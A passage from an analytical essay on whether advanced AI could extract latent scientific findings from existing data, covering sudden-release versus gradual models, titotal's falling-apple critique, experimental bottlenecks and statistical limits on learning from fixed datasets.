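The remaining findings might be bunched just above human ability, because people have already made many of the findings they can. Suppose people have made every finding below difficulty level 50, and another 10,000 are spread evenly between levels 50 and 100. If AI's ability rises steadily from 0 to 100 over ten years, it makes no new findings for the first five years and then 2,000 a year for the next five. The findings start abruptly but then come at a steady rate.

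Real human ability also spans a range of levels. In discussing competition between people and machines, AI Impacts points out that people differ in skill and that the gap between person and machine varies from task to task. The fish oil and magnesium cases show that people also miss many findings they could have made themselves.

A better reason is that findings can lead to other findings. A store of $n$ facts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each new fact adds $n$ more. *LLM Daydreaming* uses this to argue that the process is hard to exhaust. It cites a toy model by the economist Charles Jones in which innovation can continue steadily, or even explode, although people pick the easiest ideas first.

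The possible explosion can be put in terms of the release model. Suppose each finding brings an average of $m$ further findings within reach at the same level of capability. As long as $m$ is below 1, one initial finding leads to a total of

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

findings, counting itself. That makes 2 when $m$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once $m$ reaches 1, the chain can keep going until the findings run out. This is essentially how Yudkowsky's nuclear pile works, and it is probably the best argument for bunching, because a small improvement in AI could push $m$ past the critical value.

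Each finding in the chain has to be reliable enough to build on. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a chain of ten steps has only about a 35% chance of being entirely right. A system that can check its own proofs can avoid this problem, but one that proposes medical treatments often has to wait for a trial before the next step is worth taking. So $m$ could be high in mathematics and low in medicine.

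### Private data and unreleased models

People can make an easy advance early only if they have access to the data it requires. According to Tao, the astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets and owned the only really high-quality dataset of them, but he let Johannes Kepler see only small pieces of it. Kepler eventually copied the data without permission, had to fight Brahe's descendants over it, and after years of analysis worked out that the planets move in ellipses.

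Many companies guard their data in the same way. Forethought says these companies see their data as protection against competitors, and that firms selling AI to businesses now promise never to train on customers' data. Forethought expects this to change as AI improves and gets more value from the data, because developers can then offer more for it. Some owners might sell their data outright, while others might allow training only for a model that only they can use.

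If so, some archives will stay closed while AI is weak and open when it is strong, as a sudden release requires. In the model, suppose a closed archive holds 2,000 findings spread evenly over the scale, and its owner opens it when AI is at level 80. AI can then extract 1,600 of them at once, because the capability applied to that archive has jumped from 0 to 80. The burst will be smaller if the owner has already used commercial AI on the data, which it can do without letting the developer train on them.

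A developer might also keep a strong model to itself. If it releases a model at level 80 when everyone else is at level 60, 2,000 findings come out of the even store in quick succession. But the developer could have been extracting them privately for some time, in which case only their publication is sudden. Patel describes hundreds of mathematical results appearing as publicity for future models, and an outsider can't tell from such a batch how long the work took.

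*LLM Daydreaming* gives a reason to expect more secrecy of this kind. Developers might run expensive background searches on their best systems and use the results mainly to train cheaper models. Competitors could copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but they would have trouble copying insights they don't know to ask about.

### New data

The store also keeps growing, so no generation of AI will ever empty it. Suppose that scientists add 500 latent findings a year to the original 10,000, again spread evenly over the scale. When AI is at level 60, it can extract 60% of the new ones immediately, while the other 40% wait for better systems. With capability still rising ten levels a year, the number extracted after $t$ years is

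$$1{,}000 + 100t$$

a year, so the rate doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 over the decade. It does so steadily, and there is still no burst.

New data support the sudden-release view more strongly if AI stops improving for a while. If capability stays at level 60 for five years, the data will come to hold 1,000 more findings that AI can't yet extract. A later jump to level 100 would release these together with the 4,000 that were already out of reach.

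## The case that the answers need new observations

The sudden-release and gradual-use views differ on when AI will extract latent findings from existing data, but both depend on the valuable findings already being there. According to the new-observations view, many of the questions people care most about can't be settled this way, however good the analysis, because nobody has made the necessary measurements.

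The blogger titotal, who has a PhD in computational physics, defends part of this view by taking Yudkowsky's example of a falling apple literally and working out what a superintelligence could learn from the video frames alone.

### What three frames show

titotal assumes that the machine is perfect at mathematics and can decode the image files. The first frame already rules out a vast number of possible worlds. Suppose the apple turns slightly before the second. Points near the middle of the red patch then move further than points near its edges. Some markings vanish at one edge, new ones appear at the other, and nothing outside the patch changes like this. The machine could guess from this that the patch is a solid object in three-dimensional space and that the picture is a flat projection of it. A third frame could show that the apple's speed is changing.

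These gains are large, and titotal thinks they lead people to expect more at the same rate. A few more frames make it more certain that the acceleration is constant, but each frame after that is close to a repeat measurement. If the errors are independent, averaging $n$ repeats shrinks the error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the 21st repeat cuts it by about 2.4% and the 2,001st by about 0.025%. A better camera doesn't help either if it has nothing useful to record. As titotal notes, a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on captures little more than a Game Boy camera would.

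Yudkowsky accepts in *That Alien Message* that redundant data add no information, so he and titotal disagree only about how much the first few frames contain.

### Why apples on camera can't reveal gravity

In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other. But a film of two falling apples would show them accelerating downwards at the same rate, even if one was heavier, and not visibly moving towards each other. This would look like evidence against Newton's theory to an analyst who knew nothing about the Earth.

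The attraction is there, but it is tiny. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times 0.1\times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about $2.7\times10^{-11}$ m/s². titotal's figure is less than a tenth of this, apparently because the post leaves out the division. With the corrected figure, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, rather than titotal's 0.1, and in empty space the two would collide after about 30 hours rather than five days.

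The conclusion still holds after the correction. If the picture shows an area a metre wide and is 1,000 pixels across, a movement of 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. A falling apple also wouldn't stay in view for ten seconds. In three frames at 30 frames a second, it would move sideways by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging over an enormous number of videos would cancel out random gusts, but two apples side by side also change the flow of air around them, perhaps in a way that always draws them slightly together. An analyst who had never heard of wind couldn't tell that pull from gravity, however many videos there were.

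The film shows things falling, but many theories would explain that. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as anything in the picture, and titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against it. This seems overstated, since an intelligent analyst would surely suspect that the world continues beyond the edge of the frame. The better argument is that no one could tell from the film which of these theories is right.

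Even an analyst who had guessed that masses attract would need to know how the force changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million under Newton's inverse-square law and about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law, a difference too small for any webcam to detect.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he used a torsion balance built for the purpose. In this device, a rod with a small ball at each end hangs level from a thin wire. A heavy ball placed beside a small one pulls it sideways and twists the wire. The Earth pulls straight down, so it doesn't turn the rod. Cavendish used a ball of about 160 kg, which attracts 1,600 times as strongly as an apple at the same distance, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out moving air. titotal writes that this type of experiment "cannot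 be conducted by accident."

General relativity is harder still to detect, because near the Earth's surface it differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion. Astronomers found the difference in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts a little more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's theory gives the extra shift per orbit as

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)} \approx 5.0\times10^{-7}\ \text{radians}$$

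where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ the size and elongation of the orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes about 43 arcseconds, or just over a hundredth of a degree. titotal gives 38, but a webcam pointed at an apple could measure neither. The other early test was the bending of starlight by the Sun, which is only 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers had to photograph it during a total eclipse.

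titotal also plays a trick on the reader. The post shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites the reader to think about how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. So pictures like these are compatible with worlds in which both theories are false.

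### Old data and new questions

People usually collect data to answer a question, and they control and record what matters for it. A later theory may depend on something they kept constant or didn't record. In the apple film, the apple's distance from the centre of the Earth hardly changes, and nobody measured the wind. More film of the same kind would reduce the random error without fixing either problem.

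Some questions in biology need new observations. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what advanced AI could achieve, argues that biologists lack good data more than they lack data in general. They rarely have measurements that separate the effect they want to study from "the other 10,000 confounding things that are going on". Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, once collected large datasets on the proteins in cells. The data did not show which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or what stage of the cell cycle the cell was in. If a sample mixes several types of cell, many different divisions of the proteins among those types would give the same totals.

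Amodei gives a starker example from particle physics, where physicists have invented a wide range of theories but can't choose between them because particle accelerators have produced so little relevant data. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. There seems to be no large data overhang here, at least for the question of which theory is true.

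Old data can sometimes answer new questions, though. The planets lie at very different distances from the Sun, so Tycho Brahe's tables contained the variation in distance that the apple film lacks, and Newton's theory could draw on them a century later. Neither titotal nor Amodei counts how often old data turn out to be useful in this way. The apple example shows that data can be useless for a particular question, but it doesn't establish that this is true of most stored data and most questions.

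Amodei thinks that biologists have overlooked a lot. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be adapted to edit genes. He suspects that scientists who are better at connecting what is already known could make hundreds of comparable discoveries, which would suggest a data overhang. But when he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments, and he says he doesn't mean a tool for analysing data. He is hopeful about Alzheimer's disease because he expects better measuring tools to reveal its causes, so he and Reed disagree less about this disease than they seem to.

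### Luuk's model of the experimental bottleneck

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues more generally that passive observation leaves many hypotheses about the physical world unresolved, and that choosing between them takes experiments under special conditions. Intelligence helps a scientist pick better experiments, but it doesn't shorten the time each one takes to run.

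Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, supports this with the example of Archimedes, who was perhaps as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity. Archimedes lacked both mathematics and observations, so the example doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing data. The model that Genewein and colleagues imagine, which has only pre-Newtonian science, also lacks both.

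Luuk also built a simulation. An agent tests hypotheses one at a time, and confirming some of them makes others testable. With probability $\beta$, which stands for intelligence, the agent picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)r$$

When productive hypotheses are very rare, the random picks almost never succeed. An agent with $\beta = 0.9$ then progresses about nine times as fast as one with $\beta = 0.1$, and never faster than that. Luuk counts the first as superintelligent and the second as ordinary, and also includes a perfect chooser with $\beta = 1$. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. The average times to make every available discovery were:

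| Setting | Ordinary | Superintelligent | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |

Even the perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting, but that is about nine tests at an assumed 100 units each. The simulation illustrates what an experimental bottleneck would do, but it can't be evidence that one exists. The ninefold limit also depends on where ordinary scientists fall on the scale, which nobody has measured. The superintelligent agent was 55 times as fast as a weaker agent with $\beta = 0.009$.

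Luuk acknowledges two limitations of the model. It fixes the time per test, so agents can't invent a faster kind of experiment. It also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, so agents can never discover that the answer was already in their data. The model therefore can't be used to estimate the size of a data overhang.

Luuk also considers discoveries that began with reasoning, and replies that even these became knowledge only when somebody confirmed them. The existence of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012, is a good example of a question that no existing data could settle, but general relativity is a good example of one that existing data could.

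### When old data were enough

On the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that relativity was already well supported before astronomers tested it at the eclipse of 1919, because it correctly gave the shift in Mercury's orbit. It says scientists discount a theory's success with known data because people are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat, and that a better reasoner wouldn't need to discount it.

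This reply is strong because the formula for Mercury contains no number that Einstein could adjust to get the right answer, and astronomers had made the measurements long before. The data alone didn't point to relativity, since astronomers had also tried to explain the shift with an undiscovered planet near the Sun, but the data strongly supported the theory once somebody had thought of it. Mercury's orbit happened to contain an effect large enough to measure, whereas physicists looking for the Higgs boson had to build a machine that could produce one.

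Yudkowsky can also say that he claimed only that the machine would be considering general relativity, and that titotal is attacking a stronger claim. titotal considers this reading but answers that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations too, and that what matters is whether the machine could use what it learned from the frames. Both points seem right. The calculations about apples don't refute the weaker claim, because a film that can't distinguish between theories leaves relativity possible. But the machine would be considering relativity more because of its mathematics than because of the apple, and a list of theories that the data allow is mainly useful for deciding what to test next.

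A real AI system would also start with far more than three frames, and could read about general relativity in a textbook. titotal accepts this and claims only that some conclusions will still be beyond any intelligence that lacks the right observations. The apple example doesn't show where that limit lies for a system that has read all of published science.

### How few experiments might be enough

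Even when existing data can't settle a question, analyzing them better can reduce the number of new observations needed. Suppose the data leave an ordinary analyst with 1,000 candidate explanations and a better analyst with 16. If each test can rule out half of the remaining candidates, the ordinary analyst needs ten tests and the better one needs four. At six months per test, the ordinary analyst would take five years and the better one would take two.

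If Anyone Builds It suggests several other ways to save time on experiments. A fast thinker could look for a quicker test that is equally reliable, or run many crude tests at once. It could also combine several experiments into one and separate the results afterwards, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. The last idea suits engineering better than medicine, where a treatment designed for ten possible causes might have the side effects of ten separate treatments.

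Running tests side by side could save the most time. If the ordinary analyst could design all ten tests in advance, they could run at the same time and finish in six months. But often one experiment's result determines what the next should be, or provides the tool for it. For this reason Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of biological progress in one year, though he finds 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years conceivable. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his essay, doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks.

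Settling this would require estimating how many rounds of experiments a particular technology needs and how long each round would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a similar exercise: specifying what AI systems can do, then estimating the time or resources those systems would need to develop a given technology. It says almost nobody is doing this.

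## How much a better analyst can learn from a fixed dataset

The new-observations view differs from the other two on how much a better analyst could learn from a fixed dataset. Four standard results from statistics and information theory show which kinds of gain are possible and roughly how large they can be, though no theorem gives the size of the data overhang.

### Analysis can't add information

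Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it three times. One coin is fair and the other has heads on both sides. An analyst sees the tosses and wants to know which coin it was.

Statisticians write the unknown as $\theta$ and the data as $X$. The *mutual information* $I(\theta;X)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which the data reduce uncertainty about $\theta$. An analyst who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed starts with one bit of uncertainty. A single tail would prove that the coin is fair, while three heads in three tosses would raise the chance that it is two-headed to 8/9. On average, three tosses provide about 0.72 bits.

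An analysis is any procedure that turns the data into a result $T(X)$, such as an average, a graph or an AI system's report. The *data-processing inequality* is

$$I(\theta;T(X)) \le I(\theta;X)$$

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the dataset is three tosses of it. An analyst who looks only at the first toss learns, on average, 0.31 bits about which kind of coin it is. An analyst who checks whether any of the three tosses came up tails learns 0.72 bits. No method can get more from those tosses, because nothing else about them helps identify the coin. A fourth toss would raise the maximum to 0.83 bits.

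A fixed dataset therefore limits what anyone can learn from it, but people may be well below that limit. An analyst who looks only at the first toss wastes more than half of the information. Published papers can leave out much of the information in the measurements behind them, because they are also the result of an analysis.

The inequality also assumes an analyst with unlimited computing power, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The product of two large prime numbers, for example, determines both primes, but a real analyst may be unable to find them.

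In one experiment, a language model had to predict the result of applying a simple rule four times to a row of 32 cells, some of which were hidden. The computing power needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model were trying every possible starting row. If each hidden cell doubles the computing power needed, a thousandfold increase would let the model handle only about ten more hidden cells.

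Finzi and colleagues say that computation can create information for an analyst with limited resources. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because an unlimited analyst would already know everything the data imply. Some latent findings may require only more computation, because all the evidence is already available. Mathematics is the clearest case, since theorems follow from axioms that mathematicians already have.

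### How much precision a better method buys

The *Cramér–Rao bound* limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity from a given number of observations. For $n$ independent observations and an unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average,

$$\text{variance of the estimate} \ge \frac{1}{n\,i(\theta)}$$

Here $i(\theta)$ is the *Fisher information* in one observation. It is large when a small change in $\theta$ would noticeably change what one expects to observe. A method that reaches the bound is called *efficient*.

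Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by amounts that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trial has 100 patients. An analyst who takes the mean gets a standard error, or typical error, of

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100}} = 1 \text{ point}$$

An analyst who uses the median, the middle value, gets an error of about 1.25 points and would need about 157 patients to match the precision of the mean with 100. Switching to the mean therefore improves precision as much as adding 57% more patients. Under the same assumptions, even a superintelligence could not get a more precise unbiased estimate than the mean from the same 100 numbers. Halving the mean's error would take 400 patients.

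The best method depends on what the errors are like. If 2% of the readings come from a faulty device that makes them ten times as spread out, an analyst using the mean needs about 83% more patients than one using the median to get an equally precise estimate. An analyst who worked out which readings were faulty could do better than either. Greater intelligence might help an analyst notice problems like this, although the gain in this example is still modest.

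Gains can be larger when the first analysis used a crude summary. Cosmologists usually reduce a map of galaxies to its power spectrum, which describes how strongly the galaxies cluster at each scale. *SIMBIG* (2022) compared one such map with 20,000 simulated ones, which let it use smaller scales than the standard analysis could handle. The improvement was equivalent to about 60% more galaxies. *SimBIG* (2023) then used the full map instead of a summary and measured the clumpiness of matter 2.65 times as precisely as the standard analysis. Since error normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that is like having $2.65^2 \approx 7$ times as many galaxies.

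Language models show a similar gain. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with unlimited computing power. With the usual methods, repeating the text too often or making the model too large eventually worsened its predictions on new text. Kim and colleagues used a much stronger penalty against overfitting (learning the quirks of a particular sample) and averaged the predictions of many models. They estimated that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well.

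Each method's gains levelled off at a different point. As a single model grew, its prediction error approached 3.43, while averaging more and more small models brought the error down towards 3.27. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that adding rephrased versions of the training text lowered the limit for averaged models by at least another 0.12. So when one method stops improving, another may still be able to learn more from the same data.

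### When nobody can predict much

In other cases, many analysts have worked on the same dataset and gained very little. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes a competition in which 160 teams used data from a detailed study of American families to predict six outcomes, such as children's school grades. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

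Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, tried to find out why. For grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected up to age nine. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues divide the error into two parts:

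$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{learning error}$$

Irreducible error exists because children with identical records can get different grades. Interviews with 40 of the families produced examples. One girl's father died after the last data were collected, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. The records covered only the years before she was ten, so no analyst could have found these events in them.

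Learning error exists because the model hasn't found the best prediction for each kind of record. The teams had data on only 2,121 children, which is very few for so many variables. A better analyst or data on more children could reduce this error. Adding variables could lower the irreducible error but make learning harder.

The score of 0.19 doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible. None of the 160 teams did much better than a simple model, which suggests that a large part of the error is irreducible, but they could all have lacked the same insight. Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone has the expert knowledge needed to make up for the small sample.

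Some apparent gains from better analysis are mistakes. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* re-examined papers claiming that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars better than older statistical methods. In every case the claim depended on leakage, which means the model was given information that should be unavailable at prediction time. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old methods.

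### Questions that more of the same data can't settle

Some questions stay open even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a question *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would settle it, and questions about cause and effect often aren't identified.

*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives a simple example. Let $x$ follow a normal distribution, which we can take to have variance 1, and let

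$$y = 2x + n$$

where $n$ is independent, normally distributed noise, also with variance 1. Here $x$ causes $y$. The variance of $y$ is then 5, and its covariance with $x$, a measure of how they vary together, is 2.

Now suppose instead that $y$ causes $x$. Let $y$ have variance 5 and let

$$x = 0.4y + m$$

where $m$ is independent normal noise with variance 0.2. The variance of $x$ is $0.16 \times 5 + 0.2 = 1$, and the covariance is $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. These are the same as before, and for normal distributions with the same averages, nothing else could differ. Both models fit any set of observations equally well, so a billion data points would favour neither.

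The two models predict different experimental results, though. If someone forces $x$ up by one unit, $y$ rises by two units in the first model and doesn't change in the second. One good experiment could therefore show which model is right when even a billion observations can't.

Outside assumptions can sometimes replace the experiment. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) shows that the data usually reveal which variable is the cause if the noise adds to the effect and either the noise isn't normally distributed or the relationship isn't a straight line. For instance, let $x$ and $n$ each be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, again with $y = 2x + n$. The spread of $y$ is the same at every value of $x$. But the spread of $x$ depends on $y$. When $y$ is 3, $x$ must be 1, and when $y$ is 0, $x$ can be anywhere from −0.5 to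 0.5. This difference reveals that $x$ is the cause.

This works only if the assumptions are true. Peters and colleagues also assume no feedback loops and no hidden common causes, and in practice a hidden common cause is often the main worry.

A natural experiment can provide what is missing, as in research on alcohol and dementia. In *Alcohol Use and Risk of Dementia in Diverse Populations*, Topiwala, Levey and colleagues (2026) followed 559,559 American and British adults, 14,540 of whom developed dementia. Light drinkers had a lower risk than either non-drinkers or very heavy drinkers. Light drinking might protect the brain, or people might drink less because their health is already failing. In the American records, drinkers who later developed dementia had cut down faster than others in the years before their diagnosis.

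Topiwala and colleagues then used genetic variants that influence how much people drink. People inherit these variants more or less at random, and dementia can't change them. If the variants affect dementia only by changing how much people drink, one can estimate the effect of drinking as

$$\text{effect of drinking} = \frac{\text{effect of the variants on dementia}}{\text{effect of the variants on drinking}}$$

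For example, if a variant adds half a drink a week and raises the risk of dementia by 0.1 percentage points, each weekly drink adds 0.2 points.

An analysis using 641 genetic variants found no protective effect of light drinking against dementia. The risk rose steadily with consumption, and roughly tripling the number of drinks a week raised the odds by about 15% (95% confidence interval 3% to 27%).

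This is good evidence but doesn't settle the matter. Topiwala and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on assumptions nobody can verify, and they found signs that some variants affect dementia in ways other than through drinking. Their estimates are also less precise for light drinking, the range people disagree about most.

The case still gives some reason to expect a large data overhang. Half a million more questionnaires about drinking would have left the same ambiguity, whereas stored genetic data did much to resolve it. A better analyst might find many more natural experiments, including in data that seem unrelated to the question. But no analyst can use a natural experiment that never happened or that nobody recorded.

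### Searching a million hypotheses

An AI system could test far more hypotheses on old data than people have. But testing more hypotheses produces more false positives, results that look real but are due to chance.

Suppose it tests 1,000,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The usual threshold accepts a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Suppose the data are good enough to detect each true effect with a probability of 80%, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The system finds about 80 true effects, along with

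$$0.05 \times 999{,}900 \approx 50{,}000$$

false ones. Only about one in 600 of its findings is true.

Geneticists deal with this by using a far stricter threshold of $5\times10^{-8}$, or one in 20 million. Topiwala and colleagues used it to select most of their variants. It removes almost all the false positives, but it also removes true effects unless the sample is large. If all the true effects are equally strong, the expected numbers are:

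| Sample size | Threshold | True effects found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 80 | 50,000 |
| Original | $5\times10^{-8}$ | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Twice as large | $5\times10^{-8}$ | 7 | 0.05 |
| Five times as large | $5\times10^{-8}$ | 79 | 0.05 |

With the original sample, the system is more likely than not to find nothing. The 100 effects produce patterns in the data, but thousands of patterns that arose by chance look just as strong.

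The choice of correction for multiple testing can help somewhat. *A new multitest correction (SGoF) that increases its statistical power* reports simulations with 10 to 100,000 tests, in which two standard corrections lost power as the number of tests grew. SGoF gained power, but a larger share of its discoveries were false.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach statistical significance. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* examined differences in brain activity between people with and without conditions such as autism. With 30 people, statistical power was only about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant effects appeared more than five times as large as in the full dataset. This happened because an effect could reach significance in such a small sample only if chance made it look much larger than it was.

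Searching is riskier still when each question depends on earlier answers. Suppose an analyst has records of 1,000 patients, half of whom recovered, and 1,000 yes-or-no traits that have nothing to do with recovery. By chance, each trait will be slightly more common among either those who recovered or those who didn't. If the analyst counts each trait as a vote in whichever direction it leans, the combined vote will be right for about 79% of these patients but only half of new ones.

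*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that the data needed to answer questions chosen in advance grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Going from a thousand questions to a million takes about twice as much data. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the analyst reads the answers directly off the sample, the same increase can take a thousand times as much data in the worst case.

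A better method is to add carefully chosen random noise to each answer, so that it reveals less about chance patterns in the sample. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) say in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that this allows $n$ observations to support about $n^2$ questions, and that without special assumptions no method can support many more. Going from a thousand questions to a million then takes about 32 times as much data. They also prove that without randomness, an analyst with unlimited computing power can force an error after roughly $n$ questions. These results allow for an analyst who is trying to cause errors, so ordinary research may need less data.

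Analysts also have to choose their methods. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for one investment fund and the same six hypotheses. Estimates of the yearly change in trading volume varied widely, and 95% of the variation came from whether an agent had counted shares or dollars. Both choices are reasonable, so the agents needed a more precise hypothesis, not more intelligence, to know which to use.

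Review by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, they agreed much more, but largely because they copied those reports. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that changing the agents' model or persona shifted their conclusions, even among analyses that passed a quality check. Anyone who can run thousands of reasonable analyses can therefore find one that supports almost any answer they prefer, perhaps without meaning to.

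### Prior knowledge

The limits on precision apply to an analyst who has only the dataset and a few general assumptions. An analyst who also knows something relevant from elsewhere can do better. Suppose experience with similar drugs predicts the effect of the blood pressure drug with an error of 1 point, the same as the trial of 100 patients. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{1}{\text{variance}} = \frac{1}{1^2} + \frac{1}{1^2} = 2$$

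so the variance halves, as if the trial had 200 patients. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the extra information came from outside the trial.

Prior knowledge can help even more with a search. If a good theory reduces the million hypotheses to 1,000 that still include the 100 true ones, the ordinary 5% threshold gives about 80 true findings and 45 false ones. The analyst then has a list worth testing in a laboratory, without having collected any new data. An AI system that knew every field of science well might often be able to do this.

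The galaxy analyses also benefited from prior knowledge, since their simulations modeled gravity and how the survey worked. But prior knowledge can be wrong. If the prediction from similar drugs is 4 points too high, giving it equal weight with an accurate trial result makes the combined estimate 2 points too high. More trial data would gradually correct this, but an analyst with a fixed dataset has to notice the mistake some other way.

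### Pooling datasets

Suppose five hospitals each have a dataset like the one in the million-hypothesis example. Using the strict threshold, each hospital would find, on average, 0.4 of the 100 true effects. If they combined their data, they would find about 79 without collecting anything new.

Topiwala and colleagues' genetic analyses pooled data on 2.4 million people from 45 groups. Five earlier genetic studies of alcohol and Alzheimer's disease had found no effect, and Topiwala and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their study's greater statistical power. But they also counted all forms of dementia, not just Alzheimer's, so pooling may not fully explain the difference.

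Pooling can also bring together different facts about the same people. One file may contain their drinking habits, another their genes and a third their diagnoses. Linking these can let an analyst answer a question that couldn't be answered from any one file, which is a bigger change than reducing the margin of error.

Pooling doesn't remove errors that the datasets share. If people in all five hospitals understate how much they drink, combining the records gives a more precise estimate, but one with the same error.

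### New questions

Each of these limits applies to one question at a time. The mean may be the best possible estimate of how much the drug lowers blood pressure, but the trial might also have recorded headaches that nobody analysed. The 57% gain from a better average is irrelevant to questions about headaches, because a new analysis would be the first attempt to answer them.

Researchers can use some datasets to study many questions. They have published more than 1,000 papers using data from the family study in which 160 teams failed to predict grades accurately. The data can reveal differences between groups of children even though they are poor for predicting what will happen to any one child.

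New questions can still produce false positives. An analyst who searches old trials for unexpected benefits has to count every benefit they looked for, and should ideally check the promising ones in data not used in the search. Sometimes a suitable second dataset already exists. If not, the result is only a hypothesis until somebody collects new data.

### Where large gains are possible

A better analyst could learn much more from a dataset where the original researchers used a crude summary, where the answer follows from the data but takes a lot of computing to find, or where the evidence is split between files that nobody has combined. Asking new questions could bring the largest gains, because the first useful answer about a subject can come from data that nobody has yet learned anything about it from.

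A better analyst cannot learn much more from a dataset if researchers have already used an efficient method to answer the same question and nobody has relevant outside knowledge. The same is true if two explanations predict exactly the same data, or if the outcome depends on events after the last measurement. Searching for weak effects among millions of hypotheses is hopeless if the sample is small and no good theory narrows the search.

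Whether people have used up a dataset therefore depends on the question. They may have learned everything it can show about one question and nothing about another. The new-observations view is right about some questions, and no increase in intelligence can change that, but the same results leave room for a large overhang on others.

They help less in judging whether advances from existing data would come suddenly or gradually. Pooling data comes closest to producing a burst, since a fivefold increase in sample size can take researchers from finding almost none of the effects to finding most of them. But as with closed company archives, the burst would come when the owners agreed to share their data, whether or not a superintelligence had arrived.

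## What has been found by connecting published papers

Besides pooling measurements, researchers can find new hypotheses by connecting published conclusions that no one has put together. Some have done this systematically for forty years, and the practice is called *literature-based discovery*. Its history gives a rough idea of how many latent findings papers contain and how quickly AI is extracting them.

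### Swanson's method

Don Swanson's 1986 paper "Undiscovered Public Knowledge" started the field. In his method, if some papers connect concept A with concept B, others connect B with concept C, and none connects A with C, a link between A and C may be a new hypothesis.

In Swanson's fish oil discovery, C was Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes, usually in the cold. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he read the titles of papers about it and noticed that patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together easily (B). Other papers reported that fish oil (A) contains a fatty acid that reduces both. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold, but only in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease.

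Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, uses magnesium and migraine to explain the steps:

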